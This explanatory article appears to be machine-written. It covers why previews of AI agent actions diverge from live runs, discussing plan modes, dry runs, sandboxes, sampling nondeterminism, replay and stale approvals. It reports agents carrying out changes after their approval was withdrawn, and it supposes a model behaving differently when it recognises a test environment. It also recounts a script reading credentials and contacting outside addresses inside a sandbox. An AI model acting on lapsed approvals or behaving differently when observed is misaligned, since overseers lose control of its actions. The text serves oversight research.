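# Why previews of AI agent actions differ from live runs

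## What a preview is and what it assumes

An agent preview is any forecast of what an AI agent will do, or of what its actions will cause, obtained before the agent acts on real systems. Agents edit files, change databases, send messages and spend money. Some of those actions are hard or impossible to undo, so the people who deploy agents like to check them first. They read a plan or watch the agent work on a copy, and if they see nothing wrong, they let it go ahead. This often works, but the live run, in which the agent's actions take effect on real systems, is a separate event and can differ from the preview.

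### How an agent acts

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it finishes a task. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). If the model requests a call, the program executes it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The whole sequence of model outputs, tool calls and results is called the run's trajectory.

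The model only requests actions, and the surrounding program executes them. The program can therefore hold a call back, send it to a copy of the system or answer it with an invented result, and the loop will continue. That makes an agent fairly easy to preview. The preview is fragile, though, because every result goes into the prompt for the next step. If one command returns something different in the live run, the agent may act differently from then on. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, concludes that previewing every step may be infeasible where later actions depend on earlier results, and that a preview matters most at the boundary between preparing an action and executing it.

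The commit is the moment when a previewed change crosses that boundary and really happens. It is easy to see in Caper, a system that Wu, Chen and colleagues built in *Shall We Approve?* (2026). Caper takes a snapshot of a coding agent's working environment, runs the command the agent proposed, and gives a second model a report of what the command did. If the second model allows the command, Caper commits the change by keeping the new state. If not, Caper restores the snapshot. In most other arrangements, some time passes between preview and commit, and the agent or the tool has to do the work again.

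Suppose a company asks an agent to close dormant customer accounts, meaning those with no activity in the past year. The agent's preview lists 50 accounts. A manager reads the list and approves it 40 minutes later, and the agent then acts. The conclusions the manager can draw from the list depend a good deal on where it came from.

### The kinds of preview

Previews differ in how much they execute. A written plan executes the least, a tool's dry-run mode usually executes somewhat more, and a run in a sandbox or staging copy executes the most. Simulation by a language model doesn't fit this order, because the agent can go through the whole task while nothing real executes.

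A preview can be a written plan. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes plan modes as standard in agentic programming tools. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in the plan mode of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the model reads files, runs shell commands to explore and writes a proposal. In ordinary sessions, the program blocks edits until the user approves. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) introduced a similar read-only mode for Google's Gemini CLI in March.

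Such a plan can rest on real information because the agent has looked at the real files, but it can't include observed consequences because nothing has changed yet. It can also be deliberately coarse. Kumar and colleagues, who built a plan mode for Microsoft Excel, told the model to keep to seven steps of one sentence each and to leave out low-level detail. That seems sensible if the aim is to agree on what the user wants, but it leaves too little detail for a good forecast. For example, if a step reads "close the inactive accounts", what counts as activity still has to be decided during the live run.

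In a **dry run**, a tool or program goes through an operation without making its changes. How much of the operation it goes through varies widely between tools. AWS's *Query requests for Amazon EC2* documents a dry-run option for Amazon's rented servers that only checks whether the caller has the required permissions. Terraform, a tool that sets up computing infrastructure from written configuration files, does much more. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, it reads the current state of the existing remote objects, compares the configuration with that state and proposes changes that would make the two match. For the dormant accounts, a dry run like Amazon's would confirm that the agent is allowed to close accounts, while one like Terraform's would list the 50 names.

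Even within one tool, a preview may cover only some of the steps. Ansible, a program for configuring many machines at once, has a dry run called check mode. Ansible does its work through modules, and as its *Validating tasks* explains, modules that support check mode report the changes they would have made, while the others "report nothing and do nothing". Steps whose conditions depend on the results of earlier steps also produce no output. An operator therefore can't tell from a short report alone whether a live run would change little or the preview left out many steps.

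**A sandbox or staging copy.** The agent's commands really execute, but in an environment separate from production, the system that real users depend on. NIST's *Sandbox*, an entry in the US standards institute's glossary, defines a sandbox as a restricted, controlled execution environment that prevents software from accessing any system resources it isn't authorized to use. An agent's sandbox is intended to keep its actions from reaching real systems. Staging is a copy of production used for testing. The UK government's guide *Working in pre-production environments* tells government teams to test thoroughly in a staging environment that replicates production as closely as possible.

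Running a command reveals effects that its text can't show. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that proposes to clear out old build files with the standard command `make clean`. In one project, the command deletes only files that the next build will recreate. In another, it deletes the source code and the project's history, because a file in that project defines "clean" differently. The command's text is identical in both projects, but running it in a copy of each makes the difference obvious.

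The copy cannot show what happens outside it. Caper switches off network access because restoring a snapshot cannot undo a message that has already been sent. In one recorded case, a script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies read a file of credentials and then tried to connect to outside addresses. Caper captured the attempts, which was enough to block the command, but not what would have happened if a connection had succeeded. Staging copies have similar gaps. Real Python's *staging environment* describes the usual practice of allowing charges, outgoing email and calls to other companies' systems only in production. A sandbox also may not cover everything the agent can do. Bolin writes that the sandbox in Codex applies only to the built-in shell tool, and that tools the user connects from other servers have to enforce their own limits.

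A **simulator** is a program or language model that generates responses in place of a real system or user. Some simulators follow explicit rules. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests each planned sequence of actions against the rules of an artificial society before any action reaches that society. Most real systems don't have a complete set of written rules, but a language model can simulate them instead. When the agent asks to run a command, the model writes a prediction of the command's output.

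*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* gives this a compact definition. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) writes the real environment as

$$(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the system at step $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's action and $o_{t+1}$ is the output that the agent gets to see. The simulating model instead draws a predicted output

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid d, h_t, a_t)$$

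where $d$ is a written description of the environment, $h_t$ is the history of actions and outputs so far, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The state $s_t$ appears in the first formula and not in the second. The simulator has a description and a transcript, and must guess at anything about the system that neither contains. It also returns only an output, though a real action may change the state with hardly any output at all, as deleting a file often does.

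The simulator does not observe the live system. Wu and colleagues object that an emulated effect is the model's prediction of what a call will do, not what the invoked code does. *False Prophets* (2026) rates the predictions of such models as less reliable than a virtual machine (a software copy of a whole computer) but much easier to adapt to new scenarios. Real environments are often expensive to set up and slow to reset. An agent can also consult a simulator during a task. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, separates simulators that generate possible futures for the agent to choose among from verifiers that screen an action the agent has already proposed.

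All of these are attempts to avoid a trade-off. *Cordon* (2026), which surveys safeguards for agents, points out that early checks can stop an action before it does damage, while later checks can inspect more of what the agent did but may come too late to prevent damage. A preview shows behaviour beforehand, but it is not the behaviour of the live run.

### From a clean preview to a safe live run

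Concluding that a live run will be fine because the preview looked fine requires five unstated assumptions. The dormant accounts example shows how each could fail.

1. *The agent acts the same way again.* After the approval the agent searches afresh, this time counts only sign-ins as activity, and closes accounts whose owners still pay every month.
2. *The relevant state is unchanged at commit.* One of the 50 customers signs in and places an order during the 40 minutes.
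3. *Making the preview changed nothing that matters.* To draw up the list the agent opened each account record, and the system logged every opening as activity, so the live run finds none of the 50 accounts dormant.
4. *The preview environment responds as the live one would.* In the staging copy, closing an account only alters a status field, whereas in production it also sends the remaining balance to whatever bank details are on file.
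5. *No one whose behaviour matters acts differently because it is a preview.* The model recognises the staging data as a test and stops to ask about accounts that hold money, but in production it closes them without asking.

The fifth assumption covers people as well as models. It fails if a colleague approves a request marked "test" but would have questioned a real one.

If all five assumptions hold, the live run will do what the preview showed. If any of them fails, the live run may still match the preview, but the preview is no longer a good reason to expect it to. The possible damage depends on which assumption fails. A customer who comes back during the 40 minutes puts one account at risk, while a new interpretation of "dormant" could affect thousands.

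How much each assumption matters depends on the kind of preview. A written plan depends heavily on the first assumption because it leaves many decisions for later. A dry run against production reads the real state, so the fourth assumption is less of a concern than the second. A simulation by a language model depends almost entirely on the fourth. Caper executes an allowed command only once and keeps the state that the second model judged, so it mostly doesn't need the first assumption. This works only for effects that a snapshot can reverse.

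### Wrong previews and incomplete ones

A preview is wrong if its forecast was false, and incomplete if it left out what went wrong. HashiCorp comes close to this distinction when it warns that turning off Terraform's check of the current state can result in "an incomplete or incorrect plan".

HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes a clear case of a wrong preview, in which a plan lists updates that never happen when the user applies it. This occurs when one part of the configuration depends on a resource that is about to change. Terraform cannot determine certain values until the live run, so it marks everything downstream as a possible update. The error is probably harmless in most cases, though a reviewer who often sees false updates may stop reading closely. The staging copy that sends no email gives an incomplete preview rather than a wrong one, because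 a clean run there shows nothing about email.

The line between the two depends on how much the preview was meant to cover. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about approvals that also applies to previews. An application approves one change to a database: invoice 4711 goes from pending to paid. The database makes the change, but it also has a trigger, a stored rule that runs automatically, which inserts a notification that nobody approved. The paper compares the approved changes with the actual ones inside a declared boundary, the part of the system whose changes can be observed. If the record of changes within the boundary is complete, the outcome is "exact" when the record matches the approval and "diverged" when it doesn't. If the record cannot be shown to be complete, the outcome is "indeterminate", even if all the visible changes match the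 approval.

A preview used in place of the approval would have been wrong if it covered the notifications table and forecast no new entry there, and incomplete if it covered only the invoices. A blank in a preview is a forecast of "no change" only for what lies inside the preview's boundary. The preview makes no forecast about anything else, but the person reading usually sees the same blank in both cases.

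An incomplete preview can mislead even when all five assumptions hold. Suppose that closing an account also cancels any subscription the customer pays for on a relative's behalf. This happens in both staging and production, but the preview reports only account numbers. Checking afterwards may not help much. Zhang and colleagues note that rereading the invoice row would confirm the payment status but miss the notification. Similarly, a manager who looked up the 50 accounts would find them all closed, as approved, but wouldn't see the cancelled subscriptions.

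## The agent may act differently the second time

A preview shows one run of an agent. Unless the live run reuses the actions from that run, the agent has to do the task again, and a language model given the same task twice often does it differently. Some of this variation is deliberate, but the rest comes from the way computers add numbers and remains even when the operator asks for no variation.

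### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token it could write next. The software that runs the model turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, a step known as sampling. A setting, the temperature, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

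$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the agent with the dormant accounts is about to write its search and must filter on either the date of the last sign-in (score 2) or the date of the last order (score 1). At temperature 1, it filters on sign-ins 73% of the time and on orders 27% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the split is 88% to 12%. The preview and the live run could easily use different filters.

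The formula doesn't work at temperature 0, so by convention the software takes the token with the highest score. This should make every run the same, but operators can't always choose temperature 0, and the output still varies when they do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't let users set the temperature.

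### Why temperature 0 still varies

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it gets 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a language model adds so many numbers for each token that the order can still affect the result.

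Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes the change in order between runs to batch size, the number of users' requests that a server processes together. The fastest way to divide the additions among the processor's cores depends on batch size, and a different division means a different order. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so when a user sends the same request at 9:00 and at 9:40, the server may add the numbers in a different order because of other people's requests. A more common explanation is that a graphics processor does many additions at once and combines them in whatever order they finish. The paper argues that this is mostly wrong, since repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same processor a thousand times gives results that are identical to the last bit.

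The rounding differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens have almost equal scores, which happens fairly often over a long answer. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large model with publicly available weights, 1,000 times at temperature 0. This produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

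*Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect on a single consumer graphics card. All twelve temperature-0 test conditions gave 20 identical answers out of 20 when the card processed one request at a time, but four of them did not when it was processing other requests too. Fixing the random seed made no difference because the model makes no random draws at temperature 0.

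The remedy is to do the additions in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant low-level routines with such "batch-invariant" ones, all 1,000 answers were identical, but processing was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after some tuning. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a worse slowdown on shared servers, where throughput for a whole batch of eleven requests fell by 56% when just one needed deterministic output. It suggests this may be why people use deterministic inference mainly for debugging and verification.

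Newer methods of making output deterministic slow responses less. *BlockLock* (2026) holds the shape of the batch constant instead of the arithmetic and adds 5.4% to 6.9% to response time, while the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, a widely used serving program, more than doubles it. *Detent* (2026) keeps the batch-invariant approach and gets the median response time to within about 8% to 11% of the standard software. With slowdowns this small, a provider could plausibly offer determinism for previews, though customers of a hosted model can't install it themselves.

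Even then, the guarantee may not hold on different hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the accuracy of one small reasoning model at temperature 0 varied by up to 9%, and its response length by 9,000 tokens, depending on the number and type of processors and the batch size. The paper proposes doing the calculations at higher precision to reduce this variation. More importantly for agents, deterministic software gives the same output only for the same prompt, and an agent's prompt includes every tool result so far. If a result contains the current time, or a database returns the same rows in another order, the prompt changes and the guarantee doesn't apply. *Chronicle* (2026), which builds regression tests from recorded agent runs, also lists retries and changes in routing among the reasons that rerunning an agent rarely reproduces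 the original run.

### How far repeated runs diverge

If one token differs between an agent's preview and its live run, that token can end up in a command and change every step after it. The same kind of difference is harmless when it only changes a birthplace in a short biography.

The largest measurement of this variation comes from Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues where automated tests decide whether the agent's fix works. They tested three models, each with two scaffolds (the programs that run the agent's loop) and two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

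Scores did not vary less at temperature 0 than at the model's recommended setting in any of the six pairings of model and scaffold, and they varied more in four. Temperature 0 could also lower the score. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding agents, solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0. For Devstral-2, a larger coding model, the setting made no significant difference to the score.

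For DeepSWE-preview in that scaffold, the median pair of runs first differed at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues describe a pair of runs at temperature 0 in which the model Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in the web framework Django. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens. Then one continued with a plan to search for the class and the other with a plan to check the source code, a difference that gave no sign of which run would fail. In the first run, the model searched only a file it had guessed, put the method in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

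The spread of a few points is in the average over 500 tasks, where opposite changes on different tasks cancel out, but a person approving a preview cares about one task. In its better scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. So on about 37% of tasks, five attempts would include both a success and a failure. For Devstral-2 in its better scaffold, the figure is 27%.

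These were open-weight models from 2025. Current frontier models are far more capable but still have the problem, at least on hard tasks. In October 2026, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models five times each on 100 programming tasks chosen for difficulty. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit at least once on 36 tasks, and on all five runs for 15 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and on all five runs for 9, so it solved 38 tasks on some runs but not on others. Claude Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied the most of the seven models, yet its overall score varied the least from run to run. These models would presumably vary less on everyday tasks that they nearly always solve.

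Greater capability alone doesn't seem to make agents consistent. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, from early 2024 releases to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times per task on customer-service and general-assistant benchmarks. They scored the consistency of outcomes as the average of $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that solved a given task. A task that a model always solves or always fails scores 1, and one it solves half the time scores 0. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suspect that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs can vary more.

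Some tasks vary more than others between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one mid-range model five times on 32 test scenarios: 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 passed in some runs but failed in others. How much a model varies seems to depend on how many different answers it would treat as acceptable. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) had agents extract facts from technical datasheets, where there is usually one right answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 both got all 25 claims right in every repeat. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, kept the same verdict on only 13 of the 25. At the other extreme, *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) asked models to find the main themes in customer feedback. On a measure where 0 means the same themes every time, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.616 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.706. Judgement calls on data fall in between. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as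 Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), the three steadiest models reached opposite conclusions in 12% to 20% of pairs of runs on identical financial data.

"Close the dormant accounts" looks more like the feedback task, because the agent has to decide what "dormant" means, while "Close these 50 account numbers" looks more like the datasheet task.

### Whether varying arguments are harmless

Runs can differ in which tools the agent calls, in what order, or in the arguments it passes, such as the recipient of an email or the wording of a search. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured these differences separately. Six models each did 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tool calls scored 0.87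 and the arguments 0.69. The argument score somewhat understates agreement, because it counts two runs that call different tools at the same step as having no arguments in common.

Vague instructions made arguments vary more. Agreement on arguments was 0.72 for clearly specified tasks and 0.52 for ambiguous ones, such as a request for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings. Vagueness had a larger effect than switching models, so someone who wants the live run to resemble the preview should probably rewrite the request before trying another model.

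Yagubyan also concludes that varying arguments are "benign". Agents completed 90% of tasks correctly where tool order was most consistent and 61% where it was least consistent, but consistency of arguments had no significant relation to correctness (a correlation of 0.12). Yagubyan attributes this to most differences in arguments having no practical effect, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a lookup that ignores capitals.

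This is believable for those 19 tasks, but it depends on how the study judged correctness. An automatic check looked for the required tools and matched a few key arguments and the final answer against expected patterns. For one of the ambiguous tasks, it accepted any call to the calendar tool. An argument that the check didn't examine could vary without counting as an error. On many of the tasks, the varying arguments were search terms and message wording, which can vary harmlessly in many ways, whereas an account number can't. Khatchadourian (2026) writes in *Replayable Financial Agents* that the order of fields in a tool's input may be irrelevant, while a changed account identifier is "usually meaningful".

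The clinical study by Bellibatlu and colleagues shows how identical runs can vary in a setting where an action's arguments matter. They used MedAgentBench, in which an agent reads de-identified records of real patients and orders tests, medication and referrals. Two small open models each did 50 tasks five times at each of two temperatures, for 1,000 runs in all. At temperature 0.7, the larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, placed an order at least once in 43 of the 50 tasks, and its orders differed between identical runs in all 43. In 26 of these tasks, some runs placed an order and others placed none. The clinical content changed in 28, usually in a code or a recorded value, but the medication changed in five tasks and the dose in three. One run recorded a patient's blood pressure as "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure, another recorded 118 under the code for diastolic pressure, and a third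 recorded 77 under the diastolic code.

The benchmark's pass-or-fail verdict missed a lot of this. In 22 of the 43 tasks the orders changed and the verdict didn't.

This is perhaps not a big worry for someone using a frontier model. The models tested are tiny by current standards, and the researchers had also compressed them to fit on a consumer graphics card. In nearly all the cases where the orders changed but the verdict didn't, the agent was failing in a different way each time. No agent passed every run of a task while changing what it ordered, and the researchers say that a frontier model might show none of this variation. The smaller model, Qwen3-4B, never varied in clinical content in the main experiment. The study is good evidence that doses and codes can vary between identical runs, but it doesn't reliably show how often they would in a system that a hospital might buy.

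Tool order isn't safe to ignore either. In Khatchadourian's experiments on synthetic financial data, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three trials on 84% of the data-operations cases but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. Given a record with a negative trade price, the agent chose quarantine all three times but called the tool that escalates the problem to a human in only one run. A manager who previewed that run would have expected the agent to alert a colleague when it ran live. Another model called the same tools in the same order but changed its decision between trials.

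A sensible rule is to judge a changed argument by what it controls. If it sets whom to pay or how much of a drug to give, any change between preview and live run matters. If it only sets the wording of a search, the change matters when the search returns something different. It would matter in the dormant accounts example, because the search determines which accounts are on the list.

### What one successful preview says about the next run

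A good preview is still evidence about the live run, and it's possible to work out how much. Two standard measures are enough. pass@1 is the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of $k$ attempts succeed, each averaged over a pool of tasks. Let $p$ be the agent's chance of success on a particular task. Some tasks have a high $p$ and others a low one. If separate runs of the same task are independent, then pass@1 is the average of $p$ over the pool and pass^2 is the average of $p^2$. The chance that the live run succeeds, given that the preview did, is the chance that both succeed divided by the chance that the preview does:

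$$P(\text{live succeeds} \mid \text{preview succeeded}) = \frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} = \frac{\text{pass}^{\wedge}2}{\text{pass@1}}$$

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks in a pool and 10% of the time on the other half, its pass@1 is 0.50 and its pass^2 is 0.41, the average of 0.81 and 0.01. The chance that a live run succeeds is then 82% (0.41/0.50) after one successful preview and 18% after a failed one.

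The preview didn't make the agent any better. It helped to sort the tasks: a success makes it 90% likely that the task is one of the easy ones. Where there's nothing to sort, a preview is worthless in this respect. If every task in the pool had a 50% chance of success, pass@1 would still be 0.50, but pass^2 would be 0.25, and a successful preview would leave the chance of live success at 50%, exactly where it started. The formula rearranges to show this:

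$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} = E[p] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{E[p]}$$

The second term is what the preview adds, and it depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. More previews sort more finely, but with diminishing returns. In the mixed pool, two successes in a row raise the figure from 82% to 89%, and no number of successes can raise it above 90%, because that's how often the agent succeeds on the easy tasks. (Showing that a failure is really rare takes many more runs.)

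The same reasoning works with published figures. Dividing pass^5 by pass@1 gives the chance that the next four runs all succeed if the first run succeeds. That is the chance that matters to someone who previews a recurring job once and then lets it run. The figures for the first two agents come from Bjarnason and colleagues. Those for the other two come from Vrdoljak and colleagues, with their count of tasks that received full credit on all five runs used as pass^5.

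| Agent | pass@1 | pass^5 | Four more successes after a first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 15.5% | 45% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 49.1% | 77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 15% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 9% | 34% |

When DeepSWE-preview succeeds on its first run, it succeeds on all of the next four less than half the time. The chance that just the next run succeeds is higher, but at most about 82%. Each success makes the next one more likely, so the first of the four steps can't be more likely than the average step. The two frontier models can be compared with each other, but not with the older pair, which faced different tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeds slightly more often on a single attempt, but a success by GPT-6 Astra is much better evidence of further successes. The counts behind this are small (9 and 15 tasks), so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

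All these figures probably make previews look more reliable than they are in practice. Benchmarks reset everything before each run, so nothing goes out of date between attempts. They also check results with an automatic grader, whereas a manager skimming a list of 50 accounts will sometimes approve a bad one. The calculation also assumes that the agent is the same both times, which is false if the provider updates the model in between. And a live run can succeed in a different way from the one the manager approved. A programmer may not mind this if the fix passes the tests, but someone who approved closing 50 particular accounts will mind if the agent closes a different 50, however defensible its definition of "dormant".

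### Replaying the preview instead of rerunning the agent

An obvious solution is to replay the preview's tool calls instead of rerunning the agent on the task. If the preview recorded every call, a program can execute the same calls in the live run without consulting the model. Sampling, batch size and ambiguous wording then can't change the calls, because no model is choosing them.

Wang, Yu and colleagues built a system like this in *Good to Go* (2026) for recurring jobs, such as looking up the weather every half hour and adding it to a log. The agent does the job once while the program records its tool calls. The program then replaces the parts that should change, such as the date or the result of an earlier step, with blanks that it fills in on each replay. All 100 replays of one job used the same sequence of tools, and a replay of a three-step job took 0.9 seconds, compared with 7.8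 seconds for the agent.

Replay can also make it more likely that every run is correct. If an agent does a job correctly 95% of the time and runs it 30 times, the chance that all 30 runs are correct is $0.95^{30}$, about 21%. Wang and colleagues reason that with one recorded run and 29 replays, the chance stays at 95%, since only the recorded run can go wrong. This assumes that actions that were right the first time remain right. If the recorded run is bad, all 30 are bad, and the researchers acknowledge that a poor first run becomes permanent if it passes their automatic checks. An advantage of combining replay with a preview is that a person who reviews the recording has a chance to catch the problem before anyone replays it.

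A replay can only repeat actions that the preview spelled out. It can repeat a sandbox run that produced 50 calls, each with an account number, but not a plan step like "close the inactive accounts". The recorded calls also have to mean the same thing in the live system. "Close account 20817" probably will, but "close the third account in the list" may close a different account.

The larger drawback is that a replay can't respond to anything new. If one of the 50 customers signs in after the preview, an agent working afresh would query the activity records again and probably leave that customer out. A replay would close the account because its number is in the recording. Similarly, if a call returns a warning that the account has a refund pending, an agent has that warning in its prompt before it chooses the next step, while a replay executes the next recorded call. Wang and colleagues' system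 has no branches and doesn't check whether a tool's output still makes sense. *Get Experience from Practice* (2025) describes the same trade-off in older record-and-replay tools, which are accurate and efficient but generalise poorly because they stick to the recorded actions.

Checks can restore some of this. Wang and colleagues propose simple conditions before each step, such as that a file still exists. For the dormant accounts, the replay could confirm just before each closure that the customer still hasn't signed in. But somebody has to think of each condition beforehand, and part of an agent's appeal was avoiding that work. If a check fails, the program can stop and ask for a new preview or hand the task back to the agent. The second option lets the work continue, but the agent then takes actions that nobody has previewed.

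## The system may change between preview and commit

A replay guarantees that the live actions match the previewed ones, but the system can still change before they run. The list of 50 dormant accounts can be correct when the manager receives it and wrong 40 minutes later if one customer has signed in.

### Stale state and TOCTOU

Information is stale if it was true at preview but is no longer true at commit. Stale information does harm only when an action still relies on it. Programmers call the harmful case a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault. GCVE's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition*, an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the standard definition: a product checks the state of a resource before using it, but the state can change in between in a way that invalidates the check.

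The textbook example involves files. Suppose a program with administrator rights will print any file that the person asking may read.

1. Ana asks for `notes.txt`. The program checks whether she may read it, and she may.
2. Before the program opens the file, someone replaces it with a link to the payroll file, which Ana may not read.
3. The program opens `notes.txt`. The name now leads to the payroll file, so the program prints the payroll.

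The check was correct for the file it examined, but the program then opened a different file with the same name. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces faults like this to the file name, which isn't a stable reference to one file. A safer program opens the file first and then checks the file it has opened, so it keeps using that file even if the name later refers to another.

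Jiang and colleagues give a similar condition for agents that use web browsers. Let $\mathrm{Bind}(a, s)$ be the thing that action $a$ refers to when the page is in state $s$, such as a particular button or price. If $s_c$ is the state at the check and $s_u$ the state at use, the fault occurs when

$$s_c \neq s_u \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u)$$

A change in state between preview and commit is usually harmless by itself. For example, if an advert loads at the bottom of the page, "click Pay" still refers to the same button and the same amount.

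Approvals can go stale in the same way. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collected 17 security advisories for three agent products in which an agent did something its approval didn't cover. In five of them, something had changed after the approval. In one of those five, permission to run a script remained valid after the script's contents changed. In the other 12, nothing had changed, and the approval had never covered the action.

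The definition doesn't require an attacker, and the customer who signs in during the 40 minutes isn't one. But risk estimates should distinguish accidental changes from attacks. Accidental changes happen regardless of when the gap occurs, so halving its length roughly halves the risk. An attacker can choose when to act, so a short gap may be as dangerous as a long one if the attacker can make the change within it.

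### How often something changes in the gap

For accidental changes, the risk is easy to estimate. Suppose that each account's record changes once every 8 hours on average, counting automatic updates such as interest payments, and that changes arrive at random at a constant rate. The chance that a given account changes during a 40-minute approval is

$$1 - e^{-40/480} \approx 8\%$$

and the chance that at least one of the 50 changes is

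$$1 - e^{-50 \times 40/480} \approx 98\%$$

The second figure assumes that the accounts change independently. If one job updated all of them together, either all 50 would change or none would, and the chance of any change would be 8%. The average number of changed accounts is four in both cases.

Most of these changes don't matter, though. A customer who has been away for a year might come back once every two years on average. At that rate, the chance that any of the 50 comes back during the 40 minutes is about 0.2%. So almost every preview is out of date in some respect, but only about one in 500 misses a change that should stop a closure. A good defence has to detect those changes without rejecting the other previews.

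In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured accidental change in five simulated systems that adjust themselves, including a sensor network that adapts to radio interference and a program that assigns jobs to servers. Depending on the system, between 3.4% and 24.7% of actions that were acceptable when proposed were no longer acceptable eight simulator steps later. The length of a step varies between systems, so eight steps don't correspond to a fixed number of minutes.

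They also counted how often the verdict on an action changed in either direction. In two systems, the rate was already close to half after a single step and hardly rose after that, so faster approval wouldn't have helped much there.

### Why agents widen the gap

An ordinary program can check something and act on it within a fraction of a second, but an agent's model has to reason in between. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks and found an average of 6.5 seconds between the screenshot and the click (range 3 to 13).

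The gap grows with the number of steps, because each tool result stays in the prompt. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent treats a value it has read as current at every later step unless it reads the value again or receives a message about the change. An agent that reads a price at step 3 and places an order at step 60 relies on the price from step 3. Agents also tend to read widely, for instance by searching a whole code repository, which gives them more information that can go stale.

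Human approval usually adds the most delay. Forty minutes is about 370 times Xu's average. The commit also takes time. If the agent needs 10 seconds to close each account, it closes the last one more than eight minutes after the first.

Agents could make up for this by checking again before they act, but they often don't. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 office-style tasks. The instructions allowed a change only while its approval, and the conditions behind that approval, still held. Partway through each run, the approval was withdrawn or one of the conditions was changed. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows the runs in which the agent made the change anyway.

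| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

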